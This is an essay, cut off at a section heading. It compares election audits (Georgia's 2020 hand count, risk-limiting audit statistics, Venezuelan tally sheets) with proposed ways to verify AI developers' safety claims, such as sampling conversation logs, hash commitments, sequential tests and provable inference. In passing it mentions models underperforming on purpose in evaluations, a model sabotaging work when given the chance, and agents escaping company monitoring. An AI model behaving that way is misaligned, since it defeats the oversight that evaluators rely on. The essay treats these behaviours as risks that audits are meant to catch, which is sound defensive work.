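Hidden questions are most useful for claims about how a model responds to a defined kind of request. Suppose an evaluator draws 300 questions at random from a large pool and the model answers all of them safely. A model that failed on 1 percent of the pool would have less than a 5 percent chance of doing that, since 0.99^300 is about 0.049. The evaluator can then say with some confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, if the grading is accurate and the model would answer the same questions the same way for customers.

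Ballot auditors can make a similar calculation about an entire election because they draw from all the ballots cast, whereas AI evaluators can draw only from the questions somebody thought to write. MLCommons warns that test results may differ considerably from actual behavior, partly because the number of possible questions is infinite. Even a failure rate below 1 percent could mean many harmful answers from a model that handles millions of requests.

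Success is stronger evidence about a model's abilities than failure is. If a model solves hard problems that its developer has never seen, it very probably has the ability, since leaked answers cannot explain the result. If it fails, the evaluator may have asked the questions badly or given it too little time or too few tools, or the model may have underperformed on purpose. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored zero in the institute's challenges, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might well attack where attacking is easier.

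Ruling out a dangerous ability takes a determined effort to bring it out, and a fixed list of questions is a poor substitute. For high-stakes tests, some evaluators also want direct access to a model's weights so they can examine or steer what happens inside it. MLCommons says a good result on its AILuminate benchmark means only that "we have not identified critical safety weaknesses."

A hidden test can support claims only about safeguards that are running during the test. If a developer also relies on a separate filter or on banning abusive accounts, testing the model alone in an enclave does not cover those measures. Confirming a claim about the company's procedures still requires its dated records, because no test of the model can confirm such a claim.

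## Georgia's hand audit of the 2020 presidential vote

A risk-limiting audit uses a sample drawn from all the ballots cast to limit the chance that a wrong result stands. Georgia planned its first statewide audit of this kind for November 2020, but the presidential race was so close that officials counted all five million ballots by hand, and they confirmed that Joe Biden had beaten Donald Trump. Stark, who invented the method, argues in *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity* (2024) that there is no evidence the outcome was wrong, but that Georgia's counts could not show it was right.

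### How a risk-limiting audit works

Officials begin with a ballot manifest, which lists every container of ballots, the batches inside it and the number of ballots in each batch. They should check the total against the number of people who voted. Stark adds that they need to make the list from a physical inventory. A list copied from the voting system would omit any ballot that nobody scanned.

Once the manifest is final, officials publicly choose a random number, called the seed. Usually 20 people each roll a ten-sided die, according to The Carter Center's *The Georgia Risk-Limiting Audit/Hand Tally* (2021). A published computer program turns the 20 digits into a list of ballots to pull, such as the 43rd ballot in batch 4 of container 3. Anyone can enter the same seed and get the same list, so officials cannot steer the audit away from particular ballots.

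People then find those ballots and read them. In a ballot-polling audit, they only record the vote on each one. In a ballot-comparison audit, they also compare the vote with the machine's record of the same ballot.

A stopping rule determines when auditors have sampled enough ballots. One common rule for ballot-polling audits, BRAVO, works like a series of bets against the possibility that the race was really a tie. Suppose the machines gave the winner 52.5 percent of the vote and the loser 47.5 percent, a margin of 5 percentage points. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar, multiplies it by 1.05 for every sampled ballot that favors the reported winner, and multiplies it by 0.95 for every ballot that favors the loser. With a risk limit of 5 percent, the audit stops when the dollar has grown to $20.

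If the race was a tie, the two kinds of ballot are equally likely and the bet is fair. Fair bets have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning one dollar into 20, so the audit has at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly stopping. If the reported winner actually lost, that chance is even smaller.

In practice, officials draw ballots in large rounds and check the evidence after each one. *PROVIDENCE* (Broadrick, Vora and Zagórski, 2022), which proposes a newer stopping rule, gives an example with a first round of 17,272 ballots. The audit ends after that round if at least 8,725 of the ballots are for the reported winner. Otherwise, officials draw more. If the evidence is still weak after several rounds, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the machine result if the winners differ.

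### How many ballots an audit needs

If the reported result is right, a polling audit needs on average about 2·ln(1/α)/m² ballots, where m is the margin, α is the risk limit and ln is the natural logarithm. With a 5 percent margin and a 5 percent risk limit, that is about 2,400 ballots. Halving the margin quadruples the number, because the auditor is looking for a small surplus of votes for the winner in a sample that also contains many votes for the loser.

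A comparison audit needs far fewer ballots, because every ballot that matches its machine record is evidence that the machines counted correctly. Misreading one ballot can change the margin by at most two votes, by moving a vote from one candidate to the other. If the machines reported a 5 percent lead for someone who had not won, at least 2.5 percent of their records would have to be wrong. The chance of finding none of those errors in 120 randomly drawn ballots is 0.975^120, or just under 5 percent. The usual formula allows for an occasional harmless mismatch and gives about 125 ballots. At a 5 percent risk limit, the sample is roughly 6.2/m, where m is the margin as a fraction, so halving the margin only doubles the sample.

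| Reported margin | Polling audit, 5 percent risk limit | Comparison audit, 5 percent risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | About 2,400 ballots | About 125 ballots |
| 0.25 percent | About 960,000 ballots | About 2,500 ballots |

These sample sizes hardly depend on how many people voted, unless the sample is a large share of all the ballots. A city and a state with the same margin need samples of about the same size.

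### Why Georgia counted every ballot

In September 2020, Georgia's State Election Board adopted a rule that required a statewide audit with a risk limit of 10 percent. The secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, could choose which race to audit. Auditing one of the state's two Senate contests would have required only about 1,900 ballots, according to an estimate based on pre-election polls, but on November 11 Raffensperger chose the presidential race.

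Biden led by about a quarter of a percent. Auditors could not run a comparison audit because Georgia's ballots had no identifiers linking them to their machine records. The formula for a ballot-polling audit gives an average sample of about 740,000 ballots at a 10 percent risk limit, and officials would have needed a larger sample for a good chance of finishing in one round. VotingWorks (2023), the nonprofit that helped Georgia run the audit, put that sample at over one million ballots, while the Carter Center put it at about 1.5 million in its report.

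Georgia had to certify the result by November 20. Finding a million or more specific ballots, one at a time, would have taken longer than counting all of them. A complete and accurate hand count of the right ballots also has a risk limit of zero, because the auditors don't rely on a sample that could be unrepresentative by chance.

Georgia also had a political reason to count every ballot instead of a sample, since people can follow a full count without understanding the statistics. The Carter Center's observers noted that officials had done little to explain sampling to the parties or the public, and thought even a meticulous sample would have met with suspicion.

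### What the hand count found

Between November 13 and 18, teams of two sorted the ballots into a stack for each candidate and counted the ballots in each stack. They wrote the totals for each batch on a sheet, and other workers typed the totals into software from VotingWorks. The Carter Center sent 52 monitors to 25 counties, the first time it had observed election-related activities in the United States.

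VotingWorks' *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020) gives Biden 2,475,141 votes and Trump 2,462,857, a lead of 12,284. The margin differed from the machine count's margin by 0.0099 percent of the vote, or about 500 votes. The vote total differed by 0.1053 percent, or about 5,300 votes. The margin changed by no more than 0.73 percent in any county.

Officials also found ballots in Floyd, Fayette, Walton and Douglas counties that the first count had missed. The Carter Center reports that workers had not properly uploaded memory cards with about 3,000 votes. In Floyd, a scanner at an early-voting site had jammed and its memory card was corrupted, leaving out 2,600 ballots. The missed ballots were too few to change the winner, and the counties corrected their totals before the state certified the result.

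Trump then requested a recount, which under Georgia law meant scanning the ballots again. The recount ran from November 24 to December 3, and the final margin was 11,779 votes. The hand count and both machine counts produced the same winner.

Party witnesses watched the hand count closely, and the Carter Center's monitors saw Republican witnesses interfere or behave with hostility in nine counties. But the witnesses rarely disputed the sorting. The monitors recorded only one claim that a Trump ballot had gone into the Biden stack, and a supervisor checked and found no error. Some witnesses complained instead about the audit's limits, and one said that counting marks on paper "doesn't tell us whether those are legitimate votes." That was accurate, since auditors cannot tell from a ballot whether the voter was eligible.

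In Glynn, Hall and Muscogee counties, the local parties supplied volunteers to do the counting. The monitors reported only one incident with an uncooperative party witness across all three. Three counties are too few to prove much, but letting skeptics help with the count may work better than only letting them watch.

### Errors in Fulton County's counts

Georgia published the spreadsheet of results and images of Fulton County's batch sheets, so anyone could compare them. Stark counted 1,927 sheets for Fulton, which includes most of Atlanta, but only 1,916 rows in the spreadsheet. At least 11 sheets were missing from the spreadsheet. They recorded 1,582 votes for Trump, 2,288 for Biden and 65 for the third candidate, Jo Jorgensen, which the teams had counted but the reported total left out.

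| Count in Fulton County | Trump | Biden | Biden's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First machine count | 137,240 | 381,144 | 243,904 |
| Hand count as reported | 137,620 | 381,179 | 243,559 |
| Hand count with the 11 missing sheets | 139,202 | 383,467 | 244,265 |
| Machine recount | 137,247 | 380,212 | 242,965 |

With the missing sheets included, the hand count has 4,569 more votes than the first machine count. Stark suspects that workers also entered some other sheets twice, which would explain part of the difference. A year later, Georgia's Republican governor, Brian Kemp, complained to the State Election Board about duplicated entries and called the audit report "sloppy, inconsistent."

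The machine counts also had problems. In the recount, someone scanned a stack of at least 214 printed ballots twice within about five minutes. Stark could tell because the same votes appeared in the same order in both batches, including write-in votes for Willie Nelson and Alexander Hamilton. Voters suing the state over its voting machines identified 2,871 ballots that they said the recount had included two or three times. Stark checked 100 of the hand-marked ones and confirmed that 98 had been included more than once.

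These findings are evidence of poor bookkeeping in Fulton, but weaker evidence that the outcome was wrong. The missing sheets would have added 706 votes to Biden's lead, and his lead in Fulton varies by only 1,300 votes across the table's four rows. Stark sees no reason to think such problems were confined to Fulton. But the statewide margin changed by only about 500 votes between the first count and the hand count, and by about 500 again between the hand count and the final result. To change the winner, the errors would have had to favor one candidate by about 12,000 votes in all three counts.

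### What a printed ballot can prove

The hand count's agreement with the machines is good evidence that the scanners did not misread the paper on a large scale. Stark's more basic objection is about the paper itself. Georgia requires in-person voters to use a touchscreen ballot-marking device. Like Northampton's cards, the printout gives the voter's choices in text and in a barcode, here a QR code. The scanners read the code, and the hand counters read the text.

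If a faulty or hacked device had printed different votes in the code and the text, the two counts would have disagreed. But both counts would have recorded the wrong vote if the device had printed the wrong name in both places. The close match between the counts was therefore not a reason to be less concerned about the printing devices, although the Carter Center suggested that it should ease concerns about them as well as the scanners.

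Only the voter can catch such a misprint, and it is unclear how many do. In surveys around the election, 90 percent of Georgia voters said they had reviewed their printed ballots, but in the experiment Appel and Stark cite, only 7 percent of participants noticed a changed vote.

A rough calculation shows why this matters in a close race. Moving about 5,900 votes from one candidate to the other would turn a tie into a lead of 11,779. If 7 percent of affected voters noticed and corrected their ballots, a hacker would have to alter about 6,300 ballots statewide, and about 440 voters would notice the error. Some would assume they had touched the wrong name. Others might complain, but Stark says Georgia had no procedure for recording or investigating such complaints. Nobody has shown that this happened in 2020, but an audit of the printouts could not have ruled it out.

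Appel and Stark's remedy is for most people to mark their ballots by hand. Because a pen cannot be hacked, the mark on the paper is the one the voter made. Stark would keep some ballot-marking devices for voters who need or ask for them.

### Where the ballots had been

Even hand-marked ballots need a compliance audit, to show that none have disappeared and that nobody has added more. Stark describes what this would involve in Georgia. Officials would count the blank ballots they sent to each polling place and check that the same number came back as voted, spoiled or unused. They would compare the voted ballots with the number of people who signed in, and the machines' electronic records with a physical count of the paper. They would also account for every memory card, inspect the seals, and review the custody logs and security video.

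The Carter Center reported that all counties had prepared and reconciled their ballot manifests by November 11. But four of them later found ballots missing from their results. Comparing the number of voters with the number of votes counted should have revealed this sooner. Fulton County's two machine counts contained 528,776 and 527,925 ballot records, a difference of 851 that the county has not explained. Stark also reports that the county could not produce hundreds of thousands of ballot images from the first count.

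The Carter Center's monitors saw uneven security during the hand count. In one large county, an open box of ballots sat under a table during lunch, while in another, police taped off the tables and stood guard. Some boxes had so many layers of old and new tape that a monitor could not tell when they were last opened. One taped box had a hole big enough for a hand. The training for the count did not explain whether or how to use the ballot manifests.

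The Carter Center nonetheless concluded that the counties had kept the ballots secure overall, partly because so many people were watching. Stark wants officials to show that the ballots were complete and untouched, which is a higher standard than finding no visible tampering. The observers' conclusion is reasonable for the five days they watched in 25 counties, but it cannot cover what happened to the ballots between the polling places and the counting rooms.

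### The officials' reply

Raffensperger said in the Georgia Secretary of State's *Historic First Statewide Audit of Paper Ballots Upholds Result of Presidential Race* (2020) that the audit had reaffirmed the outcome of the machine count. That is fair if "outcome" means what the surviving paper showed. He also claimed that the audit proved "no votes were flipped," but no count of machine-printed ballots can establish that.

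State officials attribute the differences between the counts to human error. The Georgia Secretary of State's *2020 General Election Risk Limiting Audit* cites research from 2012 in which hand counts were wrong by up to 2 percent, while the largest difference in any Georgia county was 0.73 percent. Stark replies that the research was a laboratory experiment with 108 people and 120 ballots, none of them like Georgia's printouts. An error rate of 2 percent also would not explain the results in one Fulton precinct, where the first count gave Trump 193 election-day votes and the hand count gave him 243, while the totals for Biden and Jorgensen stayed the same. Officials could have reexamined that precinct's ballots to find out why.

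According to the reporter Mark Niesse, officials answered critics of a later audit, in 2022, by saying that paper ballots provide a check on the computers and that nobody has found evidence of tampering with voting equipment during an election. A well-designed attack on the printing devices would leave little evidence, so finding none is only somewhat reassuring. The risk has also grown since 2020. Stark says that people affiliated with Trump gained improper access to the voting system in Coffee County in early 2021, then copied and distributed its software.

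Raffensperger's office has since argued that hand-marked ballots are the bigger problem. After a runoff in June 2026, it analyzed the scanned images of all 1,111,856 ballots and announced the result in *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026). People do make stray and faint marks that a printer does not, but the analysis looked for votes that were hard to read or that the system had misread, so it would not catch a device that neatly printed the wrong name. The images also come from the voting system, so checking them cannot replace checking the paper.

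### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Sources disagree on how many states use risk-limiting audits because they count different things. The MIT Election Lab counts seven states that require them, while Governing, a magazine on state and local government, put the number at six in late May 2026. The Movement Advancement Project's *Risk Limiting Audits* lists 16 states that conduct them in some form, whether or not the law requires them. It excludes partisan ballot reviews such as Arizona's in 2021. States also have trouble with the categories, and the Election Assistance Commission's *Errata Note 2024 Policy Survey* (2026) records that Colorado, Georgia and Rhode Island all corrected their answers to the audit questions in a federal survey.

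The United States still had no national auditing standard in December 2025, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *Election Audits Across the United States* (2025). More states may adopt risk-limiting audits. In April 2026, a committee of the Connecticut General Assembly recommended a bill based on the advice of a working group on these audits.

Georgia has made the most visible change to its audits. It now draws batches of ballots at random, counts them by hand and compares each total with the machine total for the same batch. This method requires checking more ballots than comparing them one by one, but it doesn't need an identifier on each ballot. In the 2024 presidential race, 381 of the 442 batches matched exactly, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024). The office said the differences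 in the other 61 were within the expected error of a hand count.

Stark criticized Georgia for auditing only a few contests, because an audit of one race does not check the others. A law passed in the 2026 special session greatly expanded the list of contests to audit, according to Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws*. It also capped the risk limit at 6 percent for 2026 and 5 percent from 2028. On November 12, randomly picked state employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice to start a record 20 audits, as WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) reported. County workers then counted 600 batches with 1,050,204 ballots, and 99.98 percent of the votes they checked matched, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). The audits used a risk limit of 5 percent. Raffensperger called the result "hard, mathematical proof that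 their vote is secure," but the audits checked only the counting of the paper ballots.

Georgia has been slower to change the ballots. A 2024 law would have banned QR codes from the official count after July 1, 2026, but lawmakers failed to find a replacement and postponed the ban until 2028 (ABC News, *Georgia's QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms*, 2026). They also required hand recounts in some very close races for state office, but not for the US Senate or House. Removing the codes would let voters read the same record that the scanner counts, but would not ensure that they check it.

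The MIT Election Lab notes that Georgia's law also does not specify what officials must do when an audit finds discrepancies. A skeptic has little reason to trust a risk limit unless a full hand count is mandatory when the evidence is weak.

Criminal investigators have meanwhile taken up the dispute over the 2020 vote. On January 28, 2026, the FBI raided Fulton County's election center and seized its 2020 ballots and other records. By July it was assigning 260 analysts and other staff to the investigation, each with an estimated 708 records to check, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FBI directs hundreds of analysts to its probe* (2026). Groves (2026), in *FBI presses ahead with probe of Georgia's 2020 election*, notes that none of the earlier counts, audits and lawsuits had changed the result. On November 24, a judge ordered the county to give the State Election Board a digital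 copy of the seized records, which include the ballots, according to PBS News' *Georgia's Fulton County ordered to give copy of 2020 election records* (2026). Anyone who recounts the paper ballots now will also have to account for where they have been for six years, including their time with the FBI.

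## Auditing a random sample of an AI model's real use

Georgia's auditors could sample from every ballot cast. The closest equivalent for an AI model is the developer's log of real conversations. If outsiders could sample that log at random, they could check some safety claims much as a risk-limiting audit checks a vote count.

Only some claims would suit such an audit. If a developer says that serious misalignment is "very unlikely," an auditor has nothing to count. Suppose the developer says instead that its model claims to be human when a user sincerely asks in fewer than one conversation in 10,000. That claim defines what to count and sets a limit, but the developer would also have to name the period and the products it covers.

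### How the audit would work

The developer would first commit to its log by hashing each conversation as it ends and publishing the hashes every day, so that nobody could later alter a conversation unnoticed. Plain hashes would not keep short conversations private, because an outsider could guess one, hash the guess and look for a match. *SOBA* solves this for ballots by having officials mix a secret random number, called a salt, into each hash. If the audit later selects a ballot, officials reveal its salt so that anyone can recalculate the hash, while the other ballots stay hidden.

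Once the hashes are public, outsiders would supply the seed that determines which conversations are drawn. They could roll dice, as in Georgia, or several critics of the company could each contribute a number. *SOBA* allows only one seed per audit, and AI audits would need the same rule. Even if the true violation rate were twice the claimed limit, about one in 400 random samples of 30,000 conversations would contain no violations, so a developer that could redraw in private would soon find such a sample.

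Evaluators would then receive the selected conversations, check each against its hash and decide whether it broke the rule. They would count any conversation the developer could not produce as a violation, because otherwise the developer could improve its result by losing an embarrassing record. *SOBA* similarly counts a missing ballot as a vote for the runner-up.

The evaluators would set a stopping rule before drawing the sample, and that rule would decide the result. In an election, weak evidence leads to a full hand count, but nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations. If the evidence were weak here, the evaluators would report that they could not confirm the claim, and the developer would have to weaken or withdraw it. The evaluators should also publish enough for others to check the decision. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes audits of model updates that each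 produce a record of the error limits, the verdict and the stopping point. A third party can recalculate the stopping point from the logged evidence.

No AI developer appears to have agreed to an audit like this, although developers do study their own logs. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people to learn how they use its programming tool Claude Code. OpenAI has reported how often its models described real internal work as fake. Each company chose what to count and did the counting itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that auditors pick some of their cases at random, but those cases are pieces of an AI company's research, such as experiments, rather than conversations with users.

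### How many conversations evaluators would have to read

If a fraction p of all conversations break the rule, the chance that n randomly drawn conversations contain no violation is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. Evaluators who want 95 percent confidence that the violation rate is below p therefore need a random sample of about 3/p conversations with no violations.

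| Claimed limit | Sample with no violations | Same, if the judge misses a fifth of violations | Sample that allows for one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 375 | 474 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 37,500 | 47,400 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 3.75 million | 4.74 million |

As with ballots, the size of the log hardly affects how large a sample evaluators need. At two minutes per conversation, one person could read 30,000 conversations in about six months of full-time work. Reading 3 million would take 50 people a full year, so evaluators would have to leave most of the reading to an AI judge.

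If the true violation rate is p, a judge that misses a fifth of violations flags only 0.8p, so the sample has to grow to 3/(0.8p), or 3.75/p. If the evaluators stopped at 30,000 conversations anyway, they could claim only that fewer than one in 8,000 broke the rule.

Evaluators would also have to measure how many violations the judge misses, perhaps by mixing in conversations that they know break the rule. If the judge caught 80 of 100 planted violations, its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 72 percent, and a careful evaluator would raise the sample from 30,000 to about 42,000 to compensate. Even that would be enough only if the planted violations were as hard to spot as real ones. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000 would also produce about 30 false violations in a sample of 30,000, so people would have to review every flag.

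Honest developers could easily fail an audit that allows no violations. If the true violation rate were one in 20,000, half the claimed limit, a sample of 30,000 would contain at least one violation 78 percent of the time.

### Tests that may stop at any time

After finding one violation, the evaluators might want to keep sampling conversations until the results looked better. With ordinary statistics this would be cheating, because checking the result after every conversation gives them many chances to stop at a lucky moment. Election auditors avoid this problem with the betting method used in BRAVO, in which an imaginary dollar has to grow to $20 before the audit can confirm the result.

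Researchers who audit machine-learning systems use the same idea. The auditor starts with one dollar and bets against a hypothesis. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) requires that, if the hypothesis is true, the auditor's expected money is at most one dollar, no matter when the auditor decides to stop.

To test the claim about one conversation in 10,000, the auditor would bet that the true rate is lower than that. One suitable bet multiplies the dollar by 1.00009 for every conversation that follows the rule and by 0.1 for every violation, so gains and losses balance on average if the true rate is exactly one in 10,000. With no violations, the dollar reaches $20 after about 33,300 conversations, slightly more than the fixed sample of 30,000. Each violation adds about 25,600 conversations to the number needed, but the auditor can keep sampling without exceeding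 the 5 percent limit.

An AI judge could reduce how much people have to read without deciding the result itself. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026), a model predicts the label for every case, and people label only a random sample. The sample can overrepresent some kinds of case if the calculation gives those cases correspondingly less weight. Evaluators could therefore read more of the suspicious conversations without biasing the estimate. Poor predictions would lengthen the audit without making a false claim more likely to pass.

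A passing result would also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends giving each audit finding a validity period, after which people should reconsider it. But frequent audits give a false claim more chances to pass. If each monthly audit limits the chance of passing a false claim to 5 percent, a developer whose claim was false all year could still have up to a 46 percent chance of passing at least one of the twelve. The method in *Pay Only for Disagreement* spreads a single error limit over a series of model updates.

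### Users' privacy

Election officials also have to let people check records that are supposed to stay secret. Publishing every complete ballot would let anyone recount the votes, but it would also help people buy them. *SOBA* cites a ballot from Tulsa, Oklahoma, with 18 contests and more than 589,000 possible combinations of votes. A buyer could tell a voter to choose an unusual combination in the minor contests and then look for it in the published records.

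*SOBA* has officials publish the votes in each contest as a separate, shuffled file. Anyone can add up the votes, but only officials have the secret file that links them to individual ballots. Observers see whole ballots only if the audit draws them, and it usually draws a tiny share.

Sampling would protect most AI users in the same way, since a sample of 30,000 from 100 million conversations exposes 0.03 percent of them. But sampled conversations are harder to make anonymous than ballots. They may contain names, diagnoses or an employer's plans, and evaluators cannot split them up as *SOBA* splits ballots, because they need the context to tell whether a question was sincere. If the developer removed the private details, it could also remove evidence of a violation. Asking users for permission would bias the sample, since people with something to hide would refuse more often. Their conversations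 may be the most likely to break the rule. The least bad option may be for evaluators to read the full text on the developer's premises, under a duty of confidentiality, and publish only their verdicts.

Some developers may soon have no readable log to sample. In private inference, a prompt travels encrypted to a protected machine, and only the code running inside can read it (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*). OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing this. An AI judge would then have to run inside the protected machine too, with an attestation showing which judge was running.

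*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for public agencies that use AI to assess grant applications. Each assessment comes with a signed record that links the original application to the model, the scoring rules and the result. The record can show that the right model read the right text but, as Bicakci stresses, not that the model judged the application well.

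### Conversations missing from the log

Hashes show whether anyone has changed the log, but not whether it was originally complete. In November 2008, a project in Humboldt County, California, rescanned the county's paper ballots and found that the election software had dropped a batch without warning. *SOBA* relies on a compliance audit's count of printed ballots to detect such gaps.

Conversations have no equivalent of a ballot print run, but evaluators could compare the log with records kept for other reasons, such as customers' bills. The developer could also send each user a hash of each conversation as soon as it ended, and users could check that this receipt appeared in the published list. Evaluators could open ordinary accounts and collect receipts of their own.

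Receipts would expose a developer that left out a large part of its log, but hiding violations might require leaving out very little. If one conversation in 5,000 broke the rule, deleting only those would remove 0.02 percent of the log. Checking 300 random receipts would have about a 6 percent chance of revealing this. Issuing receipts immediately would help more, because to hide a violation, the developer would have to recognize it before the user got the receipt.

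Use inside the company is harder to account for than customer use because it produces no customer bills or receipts. But METR looked there for agents that might run without anyone's knowledge. An agent that had escaped the company's monitoring might not appear in the log.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that devices on AI chips and network cables might be able to show that all uses of a model are known. It expresses more doubt about methods that depend on staff, because a small deployment needs only a few people. Until such devices exist, a developer could have its claim about a public product audited, but outsiders would have no good way to check a claim about every use of the model.

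### Proving which model wrote the reply

A complete log can still be misleading if a different model wrote some of the replies. Attestation can address this if people trust the chip's manufacturer. *TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) describes another method, which takes compact fingerprints of the values a model calculates on the way to its answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that only someone who has the model's weights can check these fingerprints, and a closed model's customers don't have them.

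Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2, 2026) offers a mathematical alternative called FlashProve. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them. A program then generates a proof that those weights produced the reply to a given request. The proof is much smaller than the calculation it covers. Anyone can check it on an ordinary computer, without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer.

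Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. One Nvidia H100 chip produced proofs at about 110 tokens per second, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. A proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check.

Producing the proof takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. As recently as February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) put the slowdown from such proofs at thousands of times. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

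Proving every reply would still take a great deal of computing, but an audit needs proofs only for the replies in its sample. At FlashProve's speed, one chip could produce proofs for 30,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each in a little over three days.

Those proofs would leave much unchecked. Solberg (2026), who presents a rival system in *Sable*, notes that a FlashProve proof by default checks a single token, the one the model ranks most likely to come next. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but to a looser standard. FlashProve does not check sampling, the random choice among likely tokens that makes a chatbot's answers vary. If a provider cuts a reply short, the proof still passes as a proof of the shorter reply.

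FlashProve also works on a version of the model that calculates only in whole numbers. In tests on two sets of text, this version's first choice of token differed from the usual model's at 6.8 percent of positions in one set and 9.4 percent in the other. Some genuine replies might therefore fail the check unless the developer served customers the whole-number version.

Solberg's system covers every token, as well as the sampling and the end of the reply, for texts of up to 16,384 tokens. However, its proofs leak information, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. An audit of 30,000 conversations would exceed that number, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

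Song takes a third approach, which leaves the provider's normal service unchanged and proves only randomly chosen parts of the calculation. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the work on every reply and still pass. Lowering that allowance to 10 percent raises the number of random checks from 315 to 2,073.

Users of FlashProve also have to trust its code to some extent. The team wrote machine-checked proofs that the method is sound, but Pogorelec says the team does not promise that the paper, the checked version and the running program all match. Anthropic itself calls the work "intermediate progress."

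Even a flawless proof would show only which weights produced a reply, not whether the reply broke a rule or whether the developer had left other conversations out of the log. The evaluators would also have to confirm that the model they tested has the same published commitment as the one serving customers.

### Disputed judgments

Suppose a user asks a model to play a human detective and, ten messages later, asks whether it is human. Some evaluators would count a "yes" as a violation, while others would call it part of the game. Now suppose ten conversations in a sample of 30,000 were like this and the rest were fine. Counting none of them as violations would confirm the claim that violations occur in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations, while counting all ten would support only a limit of about one in 1,770.

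Statistics cannot resolve a disagreement about the rule an audit checks. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found racial differences in how often the program wrongly labeled people as high-risk. The developer replied that its scores were fair by another definition, under which a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group. Later analysis with an auditing tool supported each side under its own definition. Vadlamani and colleagues add that researchers have defined safety even less precisely than fairness.

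The developer and its critics should therefore agree on the wording of the rule, with examples of borderline cases, before the sample is drawn. Two people, one of them chosen by the critics, could then judge each flagged conversation separately, much as volunteers from both parties counted ballots in some Georgia counties. If they still disagree on some cases, the evaluators should publish the result with and without those cases.

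### Harms too rare or too grave to sample

In an election, an error has to be fairly common to change the winner, so a small sample of ballots can be enough to check the result. With AI, a single conversation that helped somebody build a biological weapon could be a disaster. If a service handled a billion conversations a year, a limit of one violation per million conversations would still allow 1,000 violations a year. To confirm that there were none, evaluators would have to judge every conversation correctly.

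Evaluators will often learn more about rare harms by searching for them than by sampling at random. They could start with accounts the developer has banned, conversations its filters have flagged and topics that few people ask about. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* likewise relies on warning signs when failures are uncommon. One confirmed violation would disprove a claim that something never happens. But if a search finds nothing, a skeptic can ask whether the evaluators looked in the right places, and the evaluators cannot use the result to estimate how often the harm occurs.

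A sample also covers only what has already happened. The votes in an election are fixed by the time the audit starts, but new people will use a model in new situations, and an agent may gain access to new tools. If a model would sabotage its developer's work only when it had a real opportunity, a year of harmless conversations would reveal little about what it would do then. For harms that serious, the developer needs evidence before release that the model lacks the ability or that its safeguards would work.

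## Tally sheets held by the opposition in Venezuela, 2024

An AI developer keeps the only full log of its model's conversations, so an auditor who samples the log still depends on the company for the records. Venezuela's voting system is meant to avoid that problem by giving rival parties their own copies of the results from each machine. After the presidential election of July 28, 2024, the opposition used its copies to show that the electoral council had announced the wrong winner.

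### How the sheets work

Venezuelans vote on touchscreen machines at about 30,000 polling stations. The machine prints a paper receipt, which the voter checks and drops into a ballot box. When the polls close, the machine prints a tally sheet on a long strip of paper. Each party may have a witness in the room, and every witness has a legal right to a copy of the tally sheet.

The sheets are hard to forge, according to the Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025). They are printed on special security paper and signed by poll workers and party witnesses. Each one also has a hash calculated from the votes stored in the machine, a digital signature, and a QR code that a phone can scan for the results. A forger would have to imitate these features on thousands of sheets, and other parties could expose any fake by checking it against their own copies.

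Genuine sheets could still be wrong if someone had rigged the machines. After voting ends, poll workers therefore choose some of the ballot boxes by lot, open them and count the receipts by hand in front of the witnesses. The 2024 rules called for opening about 55 percent of the boxes. Political scientist Dorothy Kronick's *On the validity of vote counts published by the Venezuelan opposition* (2024) cites a journalist covering Venezuelan elections who thought the real share was closer to 30 percent. That is still a large sample, and nobody can know in advance which boxes will be opened.

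Paper evidence had helped both the government and the opposition before 2024. Hugo Chávez's government introduced the voting machines in 2004. Kronick argues that Chávez was popular enough to win and needed a way to refute false accusations of fraud. Paper receipts did this for his successor, Nicolás Maduro, who won by 1.5 percentage points in 2013. Officials hand-counted the receipts in every box, and the totals matched the machines' almost exactly. In 2017, opposition witnesses' tally sheets showed that the official results in a state governor's race were false.

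### How the opposition collected them

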